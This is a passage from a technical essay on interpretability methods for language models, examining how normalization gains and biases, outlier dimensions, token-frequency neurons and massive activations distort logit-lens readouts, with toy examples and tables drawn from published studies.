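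Folding does change the result when an analysis uses the unembedding without the normalization. Many methods treat a token's row of $W_U$ as the token's direction in the residual stream. But the logit depends on the row multiplied elementwise by the gain, which can point in a very different direction. For example, two tokens with the rows $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they look closely related. If the gain is 0.1 on the first dimension and 1 on the second, the weighted rows are $(0.3, 1)$ and $(0.3, -1)$. Their similarity is −0.83, so states that raise one token's logit will mostly lower the other's.

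The same omission can reverse a direct logit attribution. Suppose a component of the toy model writes 4 units to dimension 1 and 3 units to dimension 2. Under the plain unembedding, the component favours "the" over "Paris" by 4 to 3. With a gain of 0.5 on dimension 1, it favours "Paris" by 3 to 2.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* also needs the folded matrix, because it splits the unembedding into directions by singular value decomposition and studies the 5 percent that the matrix passes on most weakly. Multiplying the columns by different gains changes those directions, so only the folded version identifies the parts of the residual stream that barely reach the logits.

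Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, use gain weighting to look for doubt in a model's reasoning. They take words that express uncertainty or certainty and map each word's unembedding row back to an earlier layer through $W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ and an averaged derivative of the later layers. They scale the resulting directions to length 1, average them within each group, and subtract the certainty average from the uncertainty average. They then project length-normalized hidden states onto the results. The scale factor doesn't affect this comparison of directions, but the gain does, because it changes the angles.

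*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies the final normalization, including its gain, when decoding states from Mamba models, but leaves the gain out of the token directions it uses for interventions. These interventions, called coordinate exchanges, swap the amounts of two token directions in a state. In a plain logit lens, if all gains are positive and we ignore the change in the scale factor, pushing a state along a token's unembedding row raises that token's logit, but a push of the same length along the row multiplied by the gain raises it more. A weak effect from an edit without the gain is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the token's direction.

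Folding also hides the gain's role. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce logits, as *interpreting GPT* describes, so the gain is part of what distinguishes reading a token from predicting it. After folding, the two matrices differ, and the code no longer shows that the difference came from the normalization. The folded matrix also contains weights fitted to the last layer, which is easy to forget. If one dimension has a very high gain, it can dominate every weighted row and make unrelated tokens look alike. That similarity may reflect only the scale of one coordinate in the last layer, not the meaning of the tokens.

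### The bias adds the same logits to every readout

In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ adds a constant $b_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. The vector of these constants, $W_U\beta$, is the same for every text, position and layer.

Suppose the toy model again had a gain of zero on dimension 1, but also a bias of 1 on that dimension. The bias would raise the logit of "the" from 0 to 1. For the state $(0, 2, 1, 1)$, "Paris" would still come first, with 51 percent against 27 for "the". For $(20, 2, 1, 1)$, the content logits would be only 0.20 and 0.10, so "the" would come first with 54 percent. A gain of 0.5 without a bias gives the same readout, although with the zero gain the first coordinate adds nothing directly to any logit.

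The bias therefore matters most when the rest of the readout barely distinguishes between tokens. This happens when a large coordinate with a low gain accounts for most of the state's norm, or when the state lies mainly in directions that barely affect the logits. The extreme case is near-zero gradients, from which Katz and colleagues read the comma, "the" and "and".

Those tokens are all very common, and the bias seems to encode word frequency. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) ran 5,000 web texts through GPT-2 and averaged its predictions over all positions, with and without the bias. They compared each average with the word frequencies in the training data.

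| GPT-2 model | KL divergence with bias | Without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing the bias made rare words more likely and common words less likely in every model size, though far less so in the larger models. In GPT-2 Small, the logits from the bias had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned that model on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, so the bias adapts to the training text. Removing the bias also affected generated text more in the smaller model. The perplexity of GPT-2 Small (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 19.4 to 65.9, while that of GPT-2 XL rose only from 11.4 to 12.1.

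A replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small measured this effect. On a sample of 300,000 tokens, the bias logits had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. The experimenter then measured how highly the logit lens ranked the model's own top prediction on 60 test prompts. At layer 0, the median rank in the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens was 43 with the bias logits included and 910 after the experimenter subtracted them.

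Most of that early success therefore came from a constant that favours common tokens, which are also frequent final predictions. A rank of 910 is still far better than chance, so the state contains some useful information. The rank somewhat understates this information, because the model's top prediction was computed with the bias that the corrected readout removes.

The 2020 post left out both the gain and the bias, so its readouts had no frequency term, and the early layers often gave odd words such as "Garland". With the bias, those layers would probably have shown more commas and articles, which look like sensible first guesses but may be unrelated to the text. The difference might be small, though, because the post used GPT-2 XL, where the bias has little effect on the final output.

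Whether to subtract the bias depends on the purpose of the readout. The bias is needed to predict the model's output, but not to describe what a particular state contributes. It cancels when subtracting the same token's logits in two states, but not when subtracting the logits of two different tokens in the same state.

### Four versions of the readout

Papers that report using the logit lens apply at least four different operations before the unembedding. These operations give very different results for the toy state $(20, 2, 1, 1)$ with a final gain of 0.5 on dimension 1. The last row assumes the layer's own normalization has zero gain on that dimension.

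| Operation before the unembedding | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Normalization without gain | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Final normalization | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| The layer's own normalization | 30% | 37% | 33% |

For models with RMSNorm, the first two versions always rank the tokens identically because they differ only by a division. Leaving out the gain is therefore more serious than leaving out the division for anyone who reports ranks.

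Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, define the lens as the hidden state multiplied by the unembedding matrix, with no normalization. They wanted to know why Qwen 2.5 7B often fails to recognize urgent medical messages, although a simple classifier trained on its hidden states could separate urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly. They tracked how six tokens, including "911" and "emergency", ranked in a vocabulary of 152,064. Even in cases the model handled correctly, the average rank was 118,576 at layer 0 and 103,081 at layer 22, and improved to 13,380 at layer 27, the last layer. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model represents danger in a distributed form rather than through these tokens.

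The ranks are weak evidence for that. A random ordering would give an average of about 76,000, so something pushes these tokens down in the earlier layers. It could be the content of the states, or a few large coordinates that the final gain would have weighted differently. The readout position also matters, because Basu and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, and a free-text reply rarely begins with "ambulance". The word could rank low there even if the model has recognized the emergency.

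*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the final normalization at each layer to the residual stream and separately to the outputs of attention and the MLP, and records the entropy of each readout. A classifier trained on these entropies detected false answers better than an earlier method in all 12 combinations of model and test set. Interpreting the entropies as the model's internal certainty requires the gain to be right for each layer, but detecting false answers does not, because a classifier can learn to compensate for a gain that distorts a given layer the same way every time.

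The fourth version appears in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models miscount letters. It reads the stream before each attention block and each MLP and applies that block's normalization, so the readout uses the same vector the block receives. But training fitted the normalization's gain to the block's weights, not to the unembedding. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that in Llama-2 7B, the gains before the MLPs grow almost steadily with depth. About 99 percent of dimensions follow this trend, and the remaining 1 percent change the pattern of the gains from layer to layer. With such gains, a readout could become more confident with depth even if the normalized state stayed the same.

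This may not have affected Datta and colleagues, because they used TransformerLens. If they kept its default settings, the library had already moved each block's gain into that block's weights and the final gain into the unembedding. In a model with RMSNorm, each normalization then only divides its input by the root mean square, so the block's own normalization gives exactly the same readout as the final one. The same method description can therefore refer to two different calculations, depending on a loading option.

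### States that the software has already normalized

Another discrepancy comes from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to extract hidden states. For GPT-2, Llama and similar models, the library applies the final normalization only to the last entry in the list of hidden states it returns.

Code that normalizes every entry will therefore normalize the last one twice. If all gains are 1 and there is no bias, a second RMSNorm changes nothing. Otherwise, it applies each gain again. In the toy case, this lowers the probability of "the" from 54 to 50 percent and raises that of "Paris" from 24 to 28 percent. Datta and colleagues guard against this by checking whether a vector has already been normalized before they normalize it.

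Code that applies no normalization has the opposite problem. It gives the correct output for the last entry, which is already normalized, and this makes the method look sound. But all earlier readouts lack the division and the gain, so the ranks jump at the end for a purely technical reason. This could account for part of the improvement that Basu and colleagues saw at layer 27, if their last state came from such a list.

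One can catch both mistakes by applying the complete lens to the last block's output, taken before any normalization, and checking that the logits match the model's own. This test also detects a missing gain or a misread Gemma weight.

### Models that normalize the stream itself

In the models so far, the residual stream passes from layer to layer without normalization. This is also true of Gemma 2, even though it has an additional normalization after each attention block. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* shows that this step normalizes the block's output before it is added to the stream, so the usual lens still applies.

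The original transformer and BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, add a block's output to the stream and then normalize the sum, a design known as post-norm. The gain of every normalization therefore acts directly on the stream. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) points out that zeroing one dimension's LayerNorm parameters in BERT removes that component from the hidden state. In a pre-norm model like GPT-2, the same change would affect only one block's input.

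In a post-norm model, an intermediate state would normally pass through many more normalizations before the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, developed a logit lens for this case. They studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, whose 15-layer network outputs a probability for each legal move. To read layer $k$, they set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but kept the later normalizations, recomputing the mean and standard deviation each time. In a pre-norm model, the same procedure gives the ordinary logit lens.

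They keep the later gains because every part of the state would have passed through them in a full run. The gains multiply, and a state read with ten layers to go still has 20 normalizations ahead of it. A dimension with a gain of 0.9 in each shrinks to 12 percent of its size, and one with a gain of 1.1 grows to 6.7 times its size. Leaving aside the mean subtraction, two equal coordinates with these gains would end up differing by a factor of 55. A lens that applied only the last normalization would miss nearly all of this difference.

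The readouts seem meaningful. When Sandmann and colleagues played the layers against one another at chess, the moves read from each layer were stronger than those from the layer before. Some middle layers produced winning moves that the final output did not select.

Sandmann and colleagues set the later normalization biases to zero. They reasoned that these biases, like those inside attention and the MLPs, are constant contributions from later layers, which the lens should exclude. Keeping them is also defensible. A bias may encode a general preference, such as the one for common words in GPT-2, but it may also help convert a state into the form that later parts of the network expect, in which case removing it would damage the readout. The choice made little difference for the chess network, where keeping the biases changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any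 layer.

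## Dimensions that are large for almost every token

Real models have coordinates at least as extreme as the 20 in the toy model. XLNet, a language model from 2019, has 768 dimensions. In its last layer, dimension 667 averages 180 over ordinary text, while the other dimensions average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named such coordinates rogue dimensions and studied their effect on cosine similarity, which is quite different from their effect on the logit lens.

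### How a few dimensions make all states look alike

The cosine similarity of two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ is a sum with one term per dimension:

$$\cos(h, h') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{h_i\,h'_i}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The averages add up to the layer's anisotropy, so each average is one dimension's contribution to it. The table gives results for the most anisotropic layer of each model.

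| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the top dimension | Share of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

All four transformers have 768 dimensions, so each dimension would contribute 0.13 percent of the average cosine if all contributed equally. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word a single fixed vector, had average cosines of 0.10 to 0.13, and no dimension contributed more than 11 percent. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most in each layer of the four transformers, the average cosine never exceeded 0.25.

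A coordinate with a large but constant value adds about the same amount to every similarity, so it makes all pairs look more alike without affecting their ranking. To test whether rogue dimensions also affect the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the similarities of the same pairs before and after removing the top dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, the similarities after removing one dimension explained only 3 percent of the variance in the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 5 percent. In the last layer of GPT-2, it was 82 percent after removing one dimension but 23 percent after removing three.

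These dimensions had misled earlier research. In the later layers of GPT-2, two occurrences of the same word seemed no more alike than two random words, as if context had erased the word's identity. Without the top five dimensions, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike. After standardization put all dimensions on the same scale, the last layers also matched human judgments of word similarity about as well as the middle layers did.

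### Large coordinates with little influence

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's predictions. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the new and original predictions at 10,000 positions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

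The experiment zeroed a dimension by setting its normalization gain and bias to zero. In GPT-2's last layer, the model therefore still divided by a scale factor computed using the large coordinate. The experiment shows that these coordinates contribute little to the logits directly, but it does not measure how much they shrink the other coordinates.

The lens formula explains how a coordinate can be huge and still have little direct effect. Dimension $i$ contributes this much to the difference between the logits of tokens $v$ and $u$:

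$$\frac{1}{s}\,\gamma_i\,h_i\,(W_{vi} - W_{ui})$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the size of the coordinates, but the logits also depend on each coordinate's gain and on how much the unembedding values in that dimension differ between tokens. Coordinate $i$ therefore has no direct effect, whatever its size, if its gain is zero or if column $i$ of the unembedding has the same value for every token.

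In GPT-2, the cause is probably the unembedding. Timkey and van Schijndel used the Hugging Face library, which applies the final normalization before returning the last hidden state. If they used that state as layer 12, the three dominant coordinates were large even after the gain, so their unembedding columns must have nearly the same value for every token. This would also help explain why the top dimension's share jumps from 28 percent in layer 11 to 76 percent in layer 12.

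The toy model shows why a high average cosine does not prove that a readout is biased. The states $(20, 2, 1, 1)$ and $(20, -2, 1, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Without the first coordinate, it would be −0.33. If the gain on dimension 1 is zero, the lens ranks "Paris" first for one state and "Rome" first for the other. Both readouts are too flat, but their order reflects the content. If the gain is 0.5, the lens ranks "the" first for both states, even though their cosine is still 0.98.

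A readout can also be biased without anisotropy. The states $(1, 2, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -2, 1, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.14. With a gain of 10 on dimension 1, "the" gets a logit of 7.6 and ranks first for both.

### Anisotropy in newer models

The pattern persists in newer and larger models than the four in the 2021 study. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the same sentences in ten languages. The average cosine of random pairs exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, though one XGLM model dipped to 0.57 partway through, and it reached 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found similar values in models trained on code. The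 average cosine was 0.74 in CodeLlama's least anisotropic layer and 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder's.

In four of the five families that Holmström and colleagues studied, the average cosine dropped sharply in the last two layers. A lens applied to a middle layer therefore receives states with a large shared component that is much weaker in the last layer. That component may favour certain words, depending on gains and unembedding values that the paper did not examine.

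High anisotropy can arise in different ways. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both reach an average cosine of 0.99. Holmström and colleagues needed 3,477 of 4,096 principal components (the directions in which a set of vectors varies most) to cover 98 percent of the variance in OPT, but only two in Qwen3. In OPT, all states seem to share a large offset and differ from it in thousands of directions. Such an offset adds the same logits to every readout in that layer, up to the scale factor, much like a normalization bias. In Qwen3, states differ mostly along two directions, so the effect of those directions on a readout can change from token to token. Extreme values at a few token positions may account for much of that variance.

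These two directions contained very little of Qwen3's information about the text. In a wide band of layers, a classifier given only these directions could not identify which of the ten languages the text was in, while one given everything else was at least 96 percent accurate. Anisotropy does not seem to harm the models, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and also the best at applying a task learned in English to other languages.

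A high average cosine may not require a rogue dimension. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared 19 text-embedding models. Qwen2.5-7B had an average cosine of 0.57, and its top dimension accounted for 15 percent of the variance. E5-large had a higher average cosine, 0.70, but its top dimension accounted for only 0.2 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, because a coordinate that is large but constant adds to the cosine without adding to the variance.

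### Token frequency as a cause

The two main proposed explanations for rogue dimensions are uneven word frequencies and the training algorithm.

*BERT Busters* (2021) located the weights involved. In BERT and related models, a few dimensions have unusually large LayerNorm gains and biases across successive layers. Zeroing these gains and biases damages the model badly, even though they make up less than 0.0001 percent of its parameters. This finding describes how the model produces large values, but not why it learns to do so.

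*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links these dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381. Zeroing both removes only 48 parameters out of 110 million, but it lowers accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. Zeroing two random dimensions has no effect. The size of the hidden state in both outlier dimensions correlated with the input token's frequency in the training data far more strongly than in random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removing the dimension hurt BERT's word predictions more in the late layers.

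To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights, each on a different altered version of the same text. The first version had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third kept the separators after sentences but replaced half of all occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones.

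| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

With flatter token frequencies, the model developed no outlier that it depended on heavily. But this model also performed worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the difference. The separator cannot be the main cause by itself, because making it rarer left an outlier that the model depended on even more.

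Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in models of proteins and audio, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, but they found two in a vision model. Removing both lowered the model's accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary with a few very common items, so word frequency can't fully explain the outliers.

### The optimizer as a cause

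*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines why large values fall on single coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. This is surprising because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices around it would not change what the model computes, so we would expect a large component to point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all coordinates.

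Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each hidden state's coordinates, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are. The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's hidden states had a far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the coordinates.

They then tested whether LayerNorm causes the heavy tails by replacing it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all dimensions, and the tails became, if anything, heavier. Randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against another possible cause, that the limited precision of computer arithmetic favours putting large values in separate coordinates.

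The most informative experiment applied a fixed random rotation whenever a layer wrote to the residual stream and undid it whenever a layer read from it. The model trained equally well, and the stream no longer had outliers. They still appeared inside the layers, in the coordinates in which the weights are stored. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished there too. The layers apparently build up outliers together, which requires shared coordinates.

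The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Because it does this separately for every weight, rotating the coordinates changes how it behaves, which is not true of plain gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues did not test Adam directly and called their conclusion provisional.

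Later experiments support the view that outlier dimensions result partly from how a model is trained. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) nearly eliminated outliers by changing Adam to compute its running estimates in rotated coordinates. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that outliers also shrink when an optimizer adapts less to individual weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that stronger regularization reduces their size. *S2D* (2026) reviews such results and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are preventable artefacts of training.

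The two accounts are compatible. The optimizer can explain why a large component falls on a few coordinates, and word frequency can explain why that component exists and what it represents. For the lens, the component matters more than its alignment with particular coordinates. Rotating the state $(20, 0, 0, 0)$ can give $(10, 10, 10, 10)$, in which no coordinate stands out, but the RMS is still 10, so dividing by it shrinks other signals just as much. If all dimensions share a single gain, rotating the unembedding to match also leaves every logit unchanged. A model trained without outlier coordinates could therefore still have a large shared direction that biases the lens, and kurtosis would not reveal it.

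### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

In GPT-2, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity barely affect the predictions. Macocco and colleagues found the opposite for a group of dimensions in larger models. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and recorded the last layer's activations just before the next word. They ranked the absolute values from all dimensions and passages together, and defined a last-layer outlier dimension as one whose median activation falls in the top 1 percent. Such a dimension is therefore extreme for at least half of the inputs.

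Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among its 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. Macocco and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked token was correct with all dimensions intact, with the outlier dimensions set to zero, and with all the others set to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | All dimensions | Without outliers | Only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
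| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. Macocco and colleagues multiply the activations directly by the unembedding, so they apparently measured the activations after the final normalization. Zeroing a dimension after normalization doesn't change the scale factor, so the losses in the table come from what these dimensions contribute directly to the logits, not from a change in how much they shrink the other dimensions.

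That contribution favours common words. When it kept only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. It used 195 different tokens, compared with about 7,250 when it kept 36 random dimensions. OLMo 2 predicted "the" 21,532 times, and Llama 3 mostly predicted "in", a comma or an opening bracket. Always guessing common words does poorly but still gets some passages right, since "the" and "a" were the correct answer for 7.5 percent of them.

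Removing the outlier dimensions had the reverse effect, raising the number of different tokens that Pythia predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often the model predicted each token against how often it occurs in text, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions increase in proportion to frequency. The slope was 1.35 for the full model and 0.74 without the outlier dimensions, so the model went from overusing common tokens to underusing them.

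### A nearly constant boost

These dimensions can still boost a common word when it would be wrong. Macocco and colleagues showed this by splitting each logit into a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest. When Pythia predicts "the", correctly or not, its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about 5 to the logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. When it predicts "States" instead, they still add about 5 to the logit of "the". The model still predicts "States" because the other dimensions raise its logit, relative to that of "the", by more than this boost.

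The outlier dimensions therefore act much like GPT-2's bias constant $b_v$. Mistral, Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen have no normalization bias, but a coordinate that hardly varies can have the same effect, because its contribution $\gamma_i h_i W_{vi}/s$ is nearly constant for each vocabulary token $v$. Pythia has both a bias and outlier dimensions, so outlier dimensions are not simply a substitute for a missing bias.

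The weights also suggest a fixed boost to outlier dimensions. In Pythia-12B, 52 gains in the final normalization lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and 16 of them belong to outlier dimensions, whereas chance would produce fewer than one. Outlier dimensions also have 20 of the 39 extreme biases. The output matrix of the last MLP contributes as well. Of the 43 largest spikes in its second-strongest output direction, 25 fall on outlier dimensions. In Llama 3 and OPT, the boost seems to come from the MLP alone, while in StableLM the normalization gains are especially important.

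Models learn to favour common words before they develop these dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension but already overused words like "the", "that" and "and". Between steps 3,000 and 4,000, the number of outlier dimensions rose from 22 to 38, but removing them still lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points at step 16,000 and by 8.7 points at the end of training. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the model gradually moves its preference for common words into a few dimensions, leaving the others free to respond to context.

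### Models that do not fit

Three of the eight models behave differently. OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B have few outlier dimensions and lose almost nothing without them. These dimensions' contributions to the logits largely cancel out, even for the tokens they favour most. With only its four outlier dimensions, OPT predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, but this may just be its default output when it has almost no information. Like the small GPT-2, OPT therefore has extreme coordinates with little direct effect.

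StableLM depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but not for predicting common words. Without them, it predicts fewer distinct tokens (1,821 instead of 8,029) and favours common words more. Extreme last-layer coordinates in a new model therefore don't necessarily encode token frequency. Testing whether they do requires multiplying them by the unembedding and examining the result.

BERT also gave the opposite result. Puccetti and colleagues found that without its outliers, BERT predicts common tokens more often and rare ones less often. But they chose dimensions by their LayerNorm parameters and zeroed them in every layer, which disrupts the whole computation, including attention. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last step before the logits. A badly disrupted model may predict common words because it can no longer use the context, even if the missing dimensions never favoured rare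 words. The two papers also measured different frequencies. In BERT, the outliers correlate with how common the *input* token is, whereas in the larger models they raise the logits of common *output* tokens.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found another frequency mechanism in last-layer neurons. They observed that Pythia 410M's output moves closer to the token frequencies in its training data as the model becomes less confident. They looked for neurons that control this by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, and called them token-frequency neurons.

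Stolfo and colleagues adapted the two-run test they had used for entropy neurons. In the second run, they restored the part of the logits that follows token frequency to its original value, instead of holding the scale factor fixed. If the loss changed much less in the second run than in the first, the neuron worked mainly through token frequency. Several neurons in Pythia 410M passed this test, and they found others in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small.

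When active, one of these neurons moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies by *lowering* the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This happens because the model otherwise favours common tokens more than their frequency justifies. The slope of 1.35 in Pythia-12B seems consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence because it is based only on top-ranked tokens. A model that assigns "the" a 30 percent chance in many places will rank it first in many of them, even if every probability is correct.

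Macocco and colleagues do not settle whether outlier dimensions and token-frequency neurons are part of the same mechanism. The two could overlap, because the neurons' output passes through the same MLP matrix that enlarges the outlier dimensions. However, the outlier dimensions provide a nearly constant boost, while a neuron's effect depends on how active it is for a particular text.

### What a readout from a middle layer lacks

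Most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. In every model except Gemma and OPT, the last layer has many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it, and they appear only towards the end of the network. If late layers create the boost for common words, a logit lens applied to a middle layer should not show it. This is inferred from how the lens works, and Macocco and colleagues did not test it.

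The missing boost could be large. A boost of 5 logits multiplies the odds of "the" relative to an unboosted token by about 150. A middle-layer readout without the boost would rank common words too low and rare words too high, even if the model had already computed everything that depends on the context by that layer. A researcher might then conclude that the later layers used the context to favor "the", when they had only added the same boost they add for every text.

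How much of the boost is missing probably varies between models, because the lens already includes whatever the final gain and bias contribute regardless of the state. In Pythia, the lens would therefore restore some of the boost. In Llama 3, the boost seems to come from the last MLP alone, so a readout taken before that MLP should lack nearly all of it. The gain and bias also complicate the comparison between layers. If Macocco and colleagues took the earlier layers from the library's list of hidden states, only the last layer had passed through the final normalization, and some dimensions may stand out there just because of their gain or bias.

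Token-frequency neurons make the prediction less certain. They are also in the last layer, so readouts from earlier layers lack their effect, and at least one of them suppresses common tokens.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test, in an appendix. They gave models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and grouped the top-ranked token at each layer by frequency. In the early layers, the logit lens's top-ranked token was usually not among the 1,000 most common. For Pythia-6.9B, they also averaged the probability of each token in the vocabulary. The early logit-lens readouts gave common tokens far less probability than the final output did, and the gap narrowed with depth. The tuned lens closely matched the final averages.

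We would expect this if the early readouts lacked a boost for common words. Gupta and colleagues' lens included Pythia's final normalization, so the learned bias alone was evidently not enough to provide that boost. But other explanations fit equally well. About 98 percent of the vocabulary lies outside the 1,000 most common tokens, so a readout that ranked tokens at random would also produce mostly rare ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to the lens failing to decode early layers. Large coordinates in those layers could also favour particular rare tokens.

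Two changes to the readout could help distinguish between these explanations. The first would add the average logits from the last-layer outlier dimensions to each middle-layer readout. If common words then returned to their usual ranks, followed by words that suit the context, the missing boost would be the main problem. The second would remove the contribution of the middle layer's largest coordinates from the logits while keeping the original scale factor. If the odd rare tokens disappeared, those coordinates had been producing them. Neither experiment appears to have been published.

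## Massive activations at a few token positions

Unlike rogue dimensions, massive activations are extreme at only a few positions, usually including the first token of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, and count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer.

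| Model | Two largest values | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words like "and" and "of" |

When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer are massive, and they always fall on the same two coordinates. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have massive activations only at the first token, while Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B have them at the same kinds of positions as Mixtral. Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked for coordinates that are large in at least 6 percent of tokens. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

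The models depend heavily on these few values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and that of LLaMA2-7B became infinite. Perplexity did not rise when they zeroed the same number of median-sized values, and it was unchanged in both models when they set the massive activations to their average over 100 texts. The values therefore work like constants that the model needs but that carry almost no information about the text.

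### How the values appear and vanish

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to the MLPs of one or two early layers. These MLPs multiply two linear readings of their input, so an output can grow with the square of the input. For the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

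$$F_k(\hat h) \approx \lambda_k\,(u \cdot \hat h)^2$$

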